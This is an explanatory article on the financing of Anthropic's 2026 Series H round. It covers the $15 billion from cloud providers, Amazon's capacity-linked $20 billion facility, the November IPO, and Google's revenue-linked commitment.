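# The $15 billion from Amazon and other cloud providers in Anthropic's Series H

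## What was the $15 billion in Anthropic's Series H?

On 28 May 2026 Anthropic (2026), the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, announced that it had raised $65 billion in its Series H funding round at a valuation of $965 billion. The headline gave only those two figures. Further down, Anthropic added that the $65 billion included "$15 billion of previously committed investments from hyperscalers, including $5 billion from Amazon".

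A hyperscaler, or more plainly a cloud provider, is a company that rents out computing capacity at very large scale. Here it means Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic rents machines from all three to run Claude. Part of the round therefore came from companies that Anthropic pays, so the $15 billion needs to be considered separately from the rest.

Of the $65 billion round, $50 billion was new money and $15 billion came from Amazon and other cloud providers. Amazon's share was $5 billion, and Anthropic did not name the providers of the other $10 billion. Fortune (2026) treated Amazon's share as the $5 billion that Amazon had announced in April. If so, adding the April investment to the round announced in May counts that $5 billion twice.

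Some of the $50 billion came from suppliers too. Four investment firms, Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, led the round, but the memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also took part. Anthropic described these three as "strategic infrastructure partners" and did not publish how much they invested. The $15 billion covers only the cloud providers, so the total from all suppliers was larger by an unknown amount.

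### What Anthropic sells, and why it needs so much computing capacity

Anthropic sells access to Claude, a large language model that takes in text and other material and produces text, computer code or actions. Some customers subscribe to a chat assistant. Businesses build Claude into their own software or buy products such as Claude Code, which writes and repairs programs. They can also get Claude through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, so the cloud providers sell Claude as well as supplying Anthropic and owning shares in it. When Anthropic announced Series H, it said its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was more than $47 billion.

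Anthropic uses computing capacity both to train its models and to answer customers' requests. Training adjusts a model's internal values using enormous amounts of data, and it occupies many thousands of specialised chips for long periods. Each customer request also uses chips, so computing costs rise with sales. A program that works on a task for hours uses far more capacity than a short chat. The industry measures capacity in gigawatts of electrical power, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In the weeks before Series H, Anthropic had signed for up to five gigawatts from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom.

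Buying computing capacity late is expensive, as Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 show. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, took the figures from an amended stock market filing. Revenue was $17.0 billion, about twelve times the figure of a year earlier, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic mainly blamed $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme and $5.0 billion of capacity rented at short notice, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts.

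A customer that signs early must commit to years of payments. By early November Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, and Rijo says they span two decades. Spread evenly, that would be about $45 billion a year, or two thirds of revenue at the third quarter's pace, before salaries. The payments may not be even, and revenue may keep growing. But payments for new capacity can come due before it generates sales, and a company in that position needs outside capital.

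### Rounds, valuations and kinds of promise

In a funding round, a private company sells new shares to a group of investors, usually at one negotiated price. Companies letter their rounds in order, so Anthropic's Series H followed its Series G, which raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares, so it applies the price investors paid for a small part of the company to the whole. Anthropic's valuation in Series H was $900 billion before the new investment (the pre-money valuation) and $965 billion including it (the post-money valuation).

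Quartz (2026) compared the $965 billion valuation with February's $380 billion and noted that it put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. The pre-money valuation of $900 billion is a fairer measure of what earlier shareholders gained, since the other $65 billion was the investment itself. On that basis, their shares were worth about 2.4 times as much as three months earlier.

At the round's price, $65 billion buys 6.7% of the company, $15 billion buys about 1.6% and Amazon's $5 billion buys about 0.5%. The cloud providers' stakes could be larger, because an investment promised before a round can be made at an earlier, lower price, so the same dollars buy more shares.

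Three instruments recur in these deals:

- Preferred stock is a class of shares whose holders have a claim on the company's value ahead of ordinary shareholders, for instance if someone buys the company or it closes. Amazon's is nonvoting: it carries no vote in ordinary shareholder decisions.
- A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares on agreed terms. The holder has a lender's claim to repayment if the company does badly and a shareholder's gain if it does well.
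- A commitment is a promise to invest. It may depend on conditions, and until they are met the company has a promise and no cash.

The last of these is the most confusing in news reports, because a single headline number can combine money already paid with money that may never be paid. For example, Fortune (2026) reported Google's April 2026 announcement as a commitment of up to $40 billion, of which $10 billion was immediate and $30 billion depended on milestones.

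### Amazon's and Google's stakes before April 2026

Both companies were large shareholders, or had the right to become so, long before Series H. Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025, according to its quarterly report (10-Q) for the first quarter of 2026 (Amazon, 2026). Some of those notes converted to nonvoting preferred stock in the first quarter of 2025, and more did in the first quarter of 2026.

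The remaining notes show how much such an instrument can gain. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, analyzed the final prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 share offering. Amazon still held notes with $6.2 billion of principal, the sum originally lent, which convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, or about $3.37 a share. Each $1,000 lent converts into about 297 shares, worth roughly $24,600 at the offering price of $83.

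Google had invested more than $3 billion by March 2026. Fortune, citing court documents, reported in June that Google held roughly 14% of Anthropic as straight equity and was contractually limited to 15%. A 14% stake was worth about $135 billion at the Series H valuation.

The $15 billion was more than Amazon and Google together had invested in Anthropic by the end of March, which was a little over $11 billion. But at the Series H price it would buy less than a sixtieth of the company, while Google's first $3 billion or so bought around a seventh. Most of what Amazon and Google own in Anthropic comes from their early investments, and the latest round added little to it.

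### How the terms became public

In May 2026, outsiders knew mostly what the companies had voluntarily announced. The main exception was Amazon's 10-Q, which covered the history of the notes. It also reported that since the end of March, Amazon had bought $5.0 billion of nonvoting preferred stock and agreed to a financing facility from which Anthropic can draw up to $20.0 billion in parts. The number of shares the older notes would convert into was still unknown, and in June Fortune described the conversion terms as undisclosed.

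Anthropic disclosed much more because it decided to sell shares to the public. On 1 June, four days after the Series H announcement, Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. An S-1 contains the prospectus, which investors are meant to base their decision on, and the company attaches important contracts as exhibits.

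Anthropic's 33 IPO exhibits included five financing agreements with AWS, Broadcom and Google, as well as a chip lease and a credit agreement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). For the first time, outsiders could read the conditions attached to the suppliers' money in the contracts themselves.

Anthropic blacked out many of the contract terms. SEC rules allow this for terms that a company treats as private or confidential and that are not material, meaning not important to an investor's decision. Anthropic withheld the price of each chip pod (a block of linked chips), the revenue targets that can govern Google's funding, the units of capacity that release Amazon's funding, and several conversion prices. As a result, a reader can establish that a payment depends on Amazon delivering capacity, but cannot work out how much capacity releases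 how many dollars.

Anthropic amended the S-1 several times in November. The first amendment, on 2 November, added unaudited third-quarter results and the $895.4 billion total, which the October version had left blank. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offered 825 million shares at between $70 and $78 each. The company had begun presenting itself to investors on those terms a week earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026).

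### The listing

As of early December 2026, Anthropic is a listed company, with its Class A shares trading on the Nasdaq under the symbol ANT. On 18 November, the day the SEC declared the registration effective, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83, above the range it had given a day earlier, and raised the number of shares on offer to 980 million. The shares opened the next morning at $111.50, reached $114.99 and had fallen to about $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

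Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) was already the largest on record at $81.3 billion, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. The underwriters, the banks that managed the sale, then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the gross proceeds to about $93.5 billion when the offering closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders who sold shares received the rest.

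Two valuations have circulated since, and both are correct. Cape Fear Advisors traced the difference to how the shares are counted. At $83 each, the 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the sale are worth about $1.10 trillion. Including every share Anthropic may still have to issue to employees, Amazon and others brings the count to 18.1 billion and the value to about $1.51 trillion. Private rounds usually use the larger count. If Series H did, its $965 billion valuation should be compared with about $1.40 trillion, the larger value minus the new money, and the company's value had risen about 45% in under six months.

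Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold about $26.0 billion of Class N shares, which carry no vote except where the law requires one, to seven companies that supply it or its suppliers: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. They paid $83 a share, the same price as the public. The sale raised considerably more from suppliers than the $15 billion in Series H.

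Amazon was not among the seven, but after the listing it held a larger stake than Google, the other early backer. By Cape Fear Advisors' reading, Amazon's preferred stock and some of its notes became ordinary shares at the offering, which left it with 14.6% of the company against Google's 13.4%, before the underwriters took up their option. Amazon also kept notes convertible into another 1.55 billion shares, because a ceiling on its ownership limits how many can convert at once. The listing also affects Amazon's newer promises, because under the April 2026 agreement an IPO is one of the events that start a 30-month clock on the $20 billion facility.

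## Whose money was it, and at what price?

Amazon bought $5 billion of Anthropic stock twice in the spring of 2026, but only the second purchase was part of Series H. The first, which the companies announced on 20 April, was at a much lower price. The other $10 billion from cloud providers in Series H probably came mostly or entirely from Google, although Anthropic's announcement did not name the source.

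### Two purchases of $5 billion

On the day of the announcement, Fortune's *What's rarer than a unicorn?* (Roytburg, 2026) equated Amazon's share with the April investment. There was good reason to do so, because the amounts matched and Anthropic had called the money "previously committed".

But Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter, filed on 30 April, four weeks before Series H, shows that Amazon had already invested the $5 billion from April. Amazon also reported an option to invest up to another $5.0 billion in Anthropic's future funding rounds.

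Amazon's next quarterly report, filed on 31 July, shows that it invested $5.0 billion in Series H nonvoting preferred stock. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an analysis based on filings and company statements, quotes Amazon's explanation that "we exercised our option to participate in subsequent Anthropic equity financings". Drawing on the same report, EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) lists $5 billion of Series G stock and $5 billion of Series H stock, both bought in the second quarter. The headline of Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* gives the same total.

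The other investors in the Series G round bought their shares in February, but Amazon bought its in April.

Fortune's reading was therefore wrong, and adding Amazon's April investment to the Series H total does not count any money twice. "Previously committed" is still a loose description of the second $5 billion, because Amazon had the right to invest it but no obligation to. The phrase makes more sense given the financing facility Amazon agreed to in April. When Amazon used its option, the maximum Anthropic could draw from the facility fell from $20.0 billion to $15.0 billion, so the $5 billion came out of a larger sum that Amazon had already conditionally promised. Anthropic received the money early, and the total on offer from Amazon did not change.

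### Amazon's $18 billion

Amazon's payments up to 30 June 2026 were:

| Period | What Amazon bought | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 to fourth quarter of 2025 | Convertible notes | $8.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| April 2026 | Series G nonvoting preferred stock | $5.0 billion | $13.0 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Series H nonvoting preferred stock | $5.0 billion | $18.0 billion |

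The total was still about $18 billion when Anthropic listed on 19 November, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Lower figures still appeared well after the July filing. On 26 October Reuters wrote that Amazon had invested "at least $13 billion", in a list of backers that KSL published as *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. That is the $8 billion in notes plus the $5 billion announced in April, so it is correct as a minimum but leaves out the Series H purchase. Amazon made no similar announcement of that purchase, which appeared in half a sentence of Anthropic's news of the round and then in a note to Amazon's accounts.

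Reuters added that Amazon had agreed in April to invest up to $20 billion more. That amount and Reuters's earlier figure total $33 billion, as do the $18 billion Amazon had paid and the $15 billion left in the facility. The two accounts therefore agree on the maximum Amazon could invest but differ on how much it had already paid. Adding the original $20 billion to the $18 billion would count the Series H money twice.

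### The other $10 billion

In September AllMind reported that public documents did not establish where the remaining $10 billion came from. Figures published since then narrow down the possible sources a good deal.

Microsoft can have supplied at most $5 billion of the $10 billion that did not come from Amazon. In November 2025 it promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chip designer Nvidia promised up to $10 billion. AllMind notes that Series G had already included "a portion" of that money. Nvidia could have supplied some of the rest, but it mainly sells chips and is not usually called a hyperscaler. Anthropic also listed the memory chip makers separately in the same announcement, which suggests that it did not use "hyperscalers" to mean suppliers in general. If the word covers only Amazon, Google and Microsoft, then Google put in at least $5 billion, and the whole $10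 billion if Microsoft put in nothing.

Google's total supports the same conclusion. Google had invested about $3 billion by March 2026, and its April commitment included an immediate $10 billion, which brings the total to about $13 billion. Lichtenberg puts Google's investment before the IPO at about $23 billion, so Google must have paid roughly another $10 billion between April and November, which is the size of the gap in Series H.

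This extra $10 billion is separate from the shares Google bought at the listing. EconoTimes found in Anthropic's S-1 that a March 2026 agreement let Google buy up to $10 billion of nonvoting shares at the IPO price. Google bought about $10 billion of the $26 billion placement, and Lichtenberg counts that purchase in addition to the $23 billion.

There are two ways to fit Google's payments together:

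- Google bought $10 billion of stock in April, outside the round, and another $10 billion in Series H.
- Anthropic counted Google's April $10 billion as part of Series H, and Google paid the other $10 billion between June and the listing.

A separate Series H purchase by Google seems more likely, mainly because Amazon bought stock in April and again in Series H. Amazon's second purchase reduced a linked financing facility, and EconoTimes reports that, similarly, if Google bought shares at the listing, it would reduce the funding left under a linked agreement. But "previously committed" more literally describes money that Google had announced in April, and Anthropic could have met a milestone for Google's further funding over the summer. The evidence for a separate purchase is circumstantial, and a dated list of Google's share purchases would settle the question.

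The cloud providers' share of Anthropic depends on whose money it was and the price they paid. At the Series H price, $10 billion would have bought about 1.0% of the company. If the $10 billion was Google's April investment, and Google got the same price as Amazon did that month, it bought about 2.4%. The full $15 billion therefore bought between 1.6% and 2.9%.

Between the end of March 2026 and the eve of the listing, Amazon's total investment in Anthropic rose from $8 billion to $18 billion, and Google's rose from just over $3 billion to about $23 billion. Together they put in roughly $30 billion, not counting share purchases at the listing. That is twice the $15 billion that Anthropic attributed to cloud providers in Series H.

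### What $5 billion bought in April and in Series H

Amazon invested in April at a valuation of $350 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). This was the same valuation that Series G investors had used in February, before adding the $30 billion raised in that round. By April other investors were offering to invest at more than $800 billion, and Series H followed five weeks later at $900 billion.

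Those valuations exaggerate the difference in price, because Anthropic had more shares by May than it had before Series G. The share price is a better guide. *Anthropic stock*, a data page from Forge, a marketplace for private companies' shares, lists $259.14 for Series G and $589.01 for Series H. The share price rose to about 2.3 times its February level, while May's pre-money valuation was about 2.4 times February's post-money valuation.

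Anthropic appears to have since split each share into ten, so these prices must also be divided by ten to compare them with the $83 that the public paid in November. That turns $589.01 into about $58.90. Dividing the $965 billion valuation by $589.01 gives about 1.64 billion shares. After the listing there were 18.1 billion, including those Anthropic may still have to issue, and the offering and placement account for less than 1.5 billion of them.

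| | April purchase (Series G) | Series H purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation before new money | $350 billion | $900 billion |
| Price per share at the time | $259.14 | $589.01 |
| Price per share after the apparent split | $25.91 | $58.90 |
| Shares for $5 billion, after the split | 193 million | 85 million |
| Part of the company just after Series H | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Value at the $83 offering price | $16.0 billion | $7.0 billion |

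The table assumes that Amazon paid the standard price of each series and that the $965 billion valuation counts every share, including those not yet issued. Simply dividing $5 billion by $355 billion overstates the stake bought in April, at 1.4%, because it leaves out the shares that Anthropic had sold to other investors in February.

The April price was a large concession. At the $800 billion valuation other investors were offering, a share would have cost about 2.1 times the February price that Amazon paid, so Amazon got at least $10.5 billion of stock for its $5 billion. Some of those investors might have withdrawn or bargained the price down, but Series H soon showed that their offers were realistic. Less than six weeks after Amazon announced the deal, the April shares were worth about $11.4 billion at the Series H price.

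Anthropic sold the shares to Amazon at less than half the going rate, and Bloomberg Law took the price as a sign that Amazon had negotiated better terms than other recent investors. The same April deal brought Anthropic up to five gigawatts of computing capacity and the $20 billion facility, so the discount of $5 billion or more may have been part of what Anthropic paid for them. Alternatively, the companies may have settled on a price soon after the February round and taken until April to finish the contracts. Google's agreement dates from March, so Anthropic was at least working out terms with one cloud provider before April.

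Amazon gave up no protection to get the lower price. Forge lists the same terms for both series: a prior claim equal to the purchase price, and a 6% dividend that does not build up if the company skips it. If Anthropic had been sold, Amazon could have taken its money back if the price was low, or converted to ordinary shares and taken its part of the proceeds if the price was high. The April purchase had this protection on every dollar and came with 2.3 times as many shares.

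The protection ended in November, when the listing converted Amazon's preferred stock into Class N shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), these belong primarily to "strategic business partners" and have the same economic rights as the public's Class A shares.

### Did Amazon pay the full Series H price?

Amazon probably paid the same price per share as the other Series H investors, though Forge's data at first raises a doubt. Forge divides Series H into four blocks. Two of them, worth $59.5 billion together, are priced at $589.01 a share. The other two are priced at $50.48 and $20.93 and total $5.5 billion, which is close to Amazon's $5 billion. But Forge lists the same investors, including Amazon, for all four blocks, so the page does not show who bought the cheaper shares.

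The cheap blocks look like stock set aside for Amazon's old convertible notes. Their average price is $33.71 a share, or $3.37 after the apparent split. Cape Fear Advisors calculated from the final prospectus that Amazon's remaining notes convert at about $3.37 a share. Amazon agreed the terms of those notes in 2025 or earlier, when Anthropic was worth far less. A match this close is unlikely to be a coincidence. It is odd, though, that Forge's four blocks add up to the round's $65 billion, since converting an old loan into shares would not have brought in new cash. Forge may have adjusted its blocks to match the announced total.

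Amazon's shareholding is a stronger check, and it shows that Amazon cannot have paid anything like the cheap blocks' average price of $3.37 a share for its Series H stock. At that price, $5 billion would have bought about 1.5 billion shares. Amazon valued its Anthropic preferred stock at $32.0 billion at the end of March, which is about 1.2 billion shares at the Series G price. With another 193 million from the April purchase, the total would be about 2.9 billion. By Lichtenberg's figures, Amazon held only 1.94 billion shares after the listing, including some from notes that converted at the IPO.

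A smaller discount is harder to rule out this way. If Amazon had paid the February price again, it would have received about 108 million more shares than at the full price. That is under 6% of its holding, and uncertainty about the earlier note conversions could hide a difference that small. Still, Amazon's filing describes the stock as Series H, the same series that outside investors were buying, and Forge's price for the bulk of that series is $589.01. Bloomberg Law reported a special valuation for the April deal, but there is no comparable sign of one for the May purchase.

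## How does Amazon's commitment of up to $25 billion work?

On 20 April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion later. The $5 billion was a simple purchase of shares. The $20 billion is the financing facility. Each part of it becomes available only after Amazon has delivered a certain amount of computing capacity, and Anthropic then chooses whether to take the money.

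### What "commercial milestones" meant

In its announcement, Amazon gave only one condition for the later money, that it was "tied to certain commercial milestones". The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* used almost the same phrase. Bloomberg Law wrote that Amazon "may inject $20 billion more over time".

Most readers would take a commercial milestone to mean a target Anthropic had to meet, such as a level of sales. Investors often fund young companies in stages this way, so that they can stop paying if the business disappoints. "May inject" also suggests that Amazon could decide not to invest.

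Amazon's 10-Q for the first quarter, filed ten days later, describes a different arrangement. Amazon wrote that money becomes available "as we reach certain delivery milestones of compute capacity". The "we" is Amazon, which must hand over a set amount of computing capacity to reach each milestone. Amazon calls its cloud contract with Anthropic a "commercial arrangement", which is probably where the "commercial" in the announcement came from.

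Deliveries under the cloud contract release money under the facility, though the announcement introduced the investment with the word "Separately", after several paragraphs about chips and data centres.

### The facility step by step

According to Amazon's 10-Q, the facility works like this:

1. At the start, Anthropic can draw nothing.
2. When Amazon reaches a delivery milestone, part of the $20 billion becomes available.
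3. Anthropic decides whether to draw the available money, and when.
4. Amazon pays in cash. In exchange, Anthropic issues new convertible notes or, after a liquidity event, common stock. A liquidity event is one that lets shareholders sell their shares more easily, such as a stock market listing.
5. The facility ends 30 months after the liquidity event.

The second step is the unusual one because it depends on what Amazon delivers, not on how Anthropic performs. Anthropic cannot get the money sooner by selling more or building a better model. Amazon owes no money under the facility if it delivers nothing, however well Anthropic is doing.

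If Amazon delivered capacity slowly to avoid buying shares, it would lose far more in sales than it saved. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on AWS by April 2036, and Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays this money only as AWS delivers the capacity. Amazon also probably wants the shares.

Accidental delay is a more realistic risk. In the April announcement, Amazon said that the delivery timing of its Trainium AI chips, energy prices and the supply of memory chips could all differ from its plans. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon earnings preview*, reported in October that AWS had more demand than it could supply, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said its capacity was booked for 2026 and most of 2027. Amazon therefore has little spare capacity to use if a data centre opens late. The shortage does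 not show that Anthropic's deliveries are late, because some of the booked capacity is presumably Anthropic's.

Linking the money to deliveries also helps Anthropic, because the facility makes cash available at about the time the bills for new capacity arrive. Amazon's 10-Q mentions no requirement to spend that cash on AWS, though Anthropic will owe AWS a great deal by then.

The 10-Q also mentions, without giving details, that Amazon has obligations about how well its chips perform. These are part of the cloud contract, and Amazon does not say whether delivering chips that fell short of them would still count towards a milestone.

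### What the listing changed

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 was a liquidity event, and it changed the facility in two ways.

Anthropic now issues stock to Amazon for any draw, so a draw no longer creates debt. The facility now gives Anthropic the right to sell Amazon new shares, up to a fixed amount, as Amazon delivers.

These shares would probably be nonvoting Class N stock, like the shares Amazon already holds, although the 10-Q specifies only "common stock". According to Anthropic's S-1, Class N shares generally convert to voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon could eventually sell its shares to ordinary investors.

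The listing also started the 30-month period, so the facility should end around 20 May 2029. The 10-Q gives no other end date, which suggests the facility would have stayed open as long as Anthropic remained private. Anthropic's spending promise lasts almost seven years longer than the facility, and capacity that Amazon delivers in those years will not release any money.

Whether the whole facility becomes available by May 2029 depends on how quickly Amazon builds. When the companies signed the agreement, Anthropic said that it had secured up to 5 gigawatts (GW) and that nearly 1 GW of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity would come online by the end of 2026. If the milestones for the full amount require all 5 GW, Amazon would need to add about 4 GW in the following 29 months, but they may require much less.

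### The option that Amazon used in Series H

Under the facility, Anthropic decides whether Amazon invests. Under the $5 billion option that came with it, Amazon decided, and it did not have to deliver any capacity first. Each dollar that Amazon invested through the option reduced the facility by a dollar, so using all of it in Series H changed the sums as follows:

| | After the April agreement | After Series H |
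|---|---|---|
| Series G stock bought in April | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Series H stock bought through the option | none | $5 billion |
| Maximum Anthropic could still draw | $20 billion | $15 billion |
| Maximum total from Amazon | $25 billion | $25 billion |

The remaining $15 billion, which EconoTimes described as "available", is the maximum Anthropic can draw. The amount it can draw on a given day may be much smaller, and it was zero when the facility began.

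Anthropic gained certainty from the exchange because the $5 billion in Series H money no longer depended on Amazon's building schedule or an end date. But Anthropic lost the choice of whether and when to take the money.

In hindsight, Anthropic might have issued fewer shares by waiting. Amazon's $5 billion bought about 85 million shares in Series H, adjusted for the later split. If Anthropic had drawn the same sum after the listing at the offering price of $83, it would have issued about 60 million. The 25 million extra shares were worth about $2 billion at the offering price. But nobody in May could have relied on an $83 share price, and the price for a draw may not follow the market.

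Amazon bought into the round at a price that soon looked low. It used up its right to join later rounds, which may be one reason it was not among the seven suppliers that bought shares alongside the November offering.

### An invented example

The real delivery milestones are secret, so this example uses made-up ones. Suppose Amazon has to deliver five equal blocks of capacity. Each would originally have released $4 billion of the $20 billion, but Amazon's Series H purchase cut this to $3 billion. The first block is due four months after Anthropic's listing, and the others follow every six months. The facility ends in month 30, as the real one does.

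| Block | Month, if on time | Total released | Month, if ten months late | Total released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $3 billion | 14 | $3 billion |
| 2 | 10 | $6 billion | 20 | $6 billion |
| 3 | 16 | $9 billion | 26 | $9 billion |
| 4 | 22 | $12 billion | 32 | $9 billion |
| 5 | 28 | $15 billion | 38 | $9 billion |

Suppose Anthropic needs $5 billion in month 12. If Amazon is on time, it has released two blocks and $6 billion is available. Anthropic draws $5 billion, issues stock to Amazon in exchange, and leaves $1 billion for later. By month 28 Amazon has released everything, and Anthropic has two months left to draw the last part.

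If every block is ten months late, Anthropic can draw nothing in month 12 and has to find the $5 billion elsewhere. Three blocks arrive before the facility ends. The other two arrive afterwards and release no money, so Anthropic loses access to $6 billion, or 40% of the facility, even though Amazon eventually delivers all the capacity.

Anthropic would also owe Amazon less during the delay, since it pays for capacity as it arrives. But its customers would still send requests, and it might have to rent other machines at short notice to serve them, which was expensive in the third quarter of 2026. A long delay could therefore raise Anthropic's costs while postponing the money to pay them.

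In the example, the option gets Anthropic more money only when deliveries are late. If deliveries are on time, Anthropic can get $20 billion with or without the option. If they are late, it would have had $12 billion without the option, from three blocks of $4 billion each. Because Amazon used the option, Anthropic has $14 billion, with $5 billion from Series H and $9 billion from the facility.

That result depends on how the $5 billion reduction is spread. Amazon has disclosed only the new total, and the contract may not take the same amount off every milestone. If the whole reduction came off the last blocks, the total with late deliveries would be $17 billion. If it came off the first ones, the total would be $12 billion, the same as without the option. The option doesn't leave Anthropic with less money in any of these cases.

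### What the contracts leave out

As Rijo reported, Anthropic blacked out the units of capacity in its financing agreement with AWS. Therefore, even someone who knows exactly how many chips Amazon has installed cannot work out from that how many milestones it has reached.

Anthropic also withheld several conversion prices, and for the facility the price matters more than almost any other missing term. Here is what the remaining $15 billion would buy at three prices from Anthropic's recent history, compared with the 18.1 billion shares that exist or that Anthropic may still have to issue:

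| Price per share | Shares for $15 billion | Part of the company |
|---|---|---|
| $25.91 (Series G) | 579 million | 3.2% |
| $58.90 (Series H) | 255 million | 1.4% |
| $83.00 (public offering) | 181 million | 1.0% |

The facility's value to Anthropic also depends on whether the share price is fixed in advance or follows the market. Suppose the contract set a price of $58.90. While the shares traded above that, Anthropic would do better to sell stock to the public instead of using the facility. If they fell to $40, Anthropic could sell Amazon stock worth about $10.2 billion on the market for $15 billion. A fixed price would therefore insure Anthropic against a fall in its share price, at Amazon's expense. If the price followed the market, Anthropic would still have a guaranteed buyer but wouldn't be protected against a fall.

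A market price seems more likely for draws after the listing. Anthropic decides when to draw, so a fixed price would let it draw only when that was bad for Amazon. Amazon would have had good reason to refuse those terms. This is a guess based on the incentives, and Amazon may have accepted some of that risk in return for the cloud contract.

The exhibits disclose the limit on Amazon's ownership that restricts some of its older notes and could also hinder a large draw in stock.

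### Has Anthropic drawn any of the money?

As of early December 2026, neither company had reported a draw, and their published figures suggest there was none before the listing.

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by 30 June, and the total was about the same when Anthropic went public. Any draw on the commitment would have increased that total.

The notes provide a second check, because any draw before the listing would have created new ones. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that Amazon held every Anthropic note outstanding on 30 September. Amazon's 10-Q for the first quarter implies that the notes it held at the end of March had cost about $5.9 billion, which is their fair value of $42.2 billion less an unrealised gain of $36.3 billion. Anthropic's final prospectus in November put the principal at $6.2 billion. Interest added to the principal might explain the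 difference of roughly $0.3 billion, which would have been much larger after a draw of even $1 billion.

Since the listing, a draw would be in stock and would not show up in the notes. It might first appear in Amazon's annual report, which Amazon usually files in early February.

Amazon may have met its milestones despite the lack of draws. Anthropic expected new Trainium2 capacity in the first half of 2026, so Amazon may well have released some money already. But Anthropic has had little reason to take it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand. The November offering and the sale of shares to suppliers then brought in another $117.6 billion, so drawing the full $15 billion would have added only about 6% to the total.

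The facility may become more useful to Anthropic later. Anthropic has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would find it harder to sell new shares if investors lost confidence in AI companies. Amazon would still have to buy stock as Anthropic reached its milestones, at least until May 2029, unless the contract contains undisclosed exceptions.

### Amazon's promise to OpenAI

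Two months before the April agreement, Amazon had committed $50 billion to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. In both deals, Amazon paid part of the money at once and promised the rest later, and the AI company agreed to spend heavily on AWS. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract. Amazon's 10-Q shows that the conditions on the later money are very different, although The Next Web called the two deals "near-identical".

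| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at the start | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| Promised for later | Up to $20 billion | $35 billion |
| Condition | Amazon delivers computing capacity | OpenAI meets certain milestones or lists its shares in the US |
| Who chooses | Anthropic decides whether to draw | Amazon may buy early, but must buy once the condition is met |
| What Amazon receives | Convertible notes, or common stock after a liquidity event | Preferred stock, or listed common stock at the same effective price |
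| End date | 30 months after a liquidity event | 31 December 2028, or earlier in some circumstances |

The term "commercial milestones" describes OpenAI's milestones much better than Anthropic's, because OpenAI itself has to meet them. OpenAI can also get the money by listing its shares, even if it hasn't met the milestones. Anthropic's listing released no money and set an end date for its facility.

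The price is also clearer in OpenAI's case. Amazon can buy the remaining shares at the price it paid in early 2026 even if OpenAI becomes more valuable, and it must pay that price if OpenAI meets the condition after losing value. Amazon's price risk with Anthropic depends on terms that Anthropic blacked out.

Amazon can afford its commitments to both Anthropic and OpenAI. After Series H it could still have to pay Anthropic $15 billion and OpenAI $35 billion, and it had $143.1 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of March. But it is also paying for the data centres that it must finish before Anthropic can draw the money. Amazon spent $151.0 billion on property and equipment in the year to March, slightly more than the $148.5 billion in cash from its operations.

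## How do the commitments of Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom differ?

On 24 April 2026, four days after Amazon's announcement, Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic. Both deals provided some cash at once and a larger sum that depended on milestones. Amazon's later money becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, while Google's depends largely on how much revenue Anthropic earns.

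Microsoft and Nvidia had made smaller promises the previous November. Broadcom, which supplies chips and is not a cloud provider, promised no cash but agreed to let Anthropic pay part of its chip rent by taking on debt to Broadcom.

### Google's $40 billion

Google paid the first $10 billion in cash at a valuation of $350 billion, the same valuation as Amazon's investment in April. The other $30 billion depended on Anthropic meeting performance targets.

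The contracts that Anthropic filed in October show that at least some of those targets are for its revenue. According to Rijo, Google can tie the $30 billion to that revenue, which leaves open whether every payment has a revenue target. Anthropic blacked out the figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether the next target is just above current sales or several times higher.

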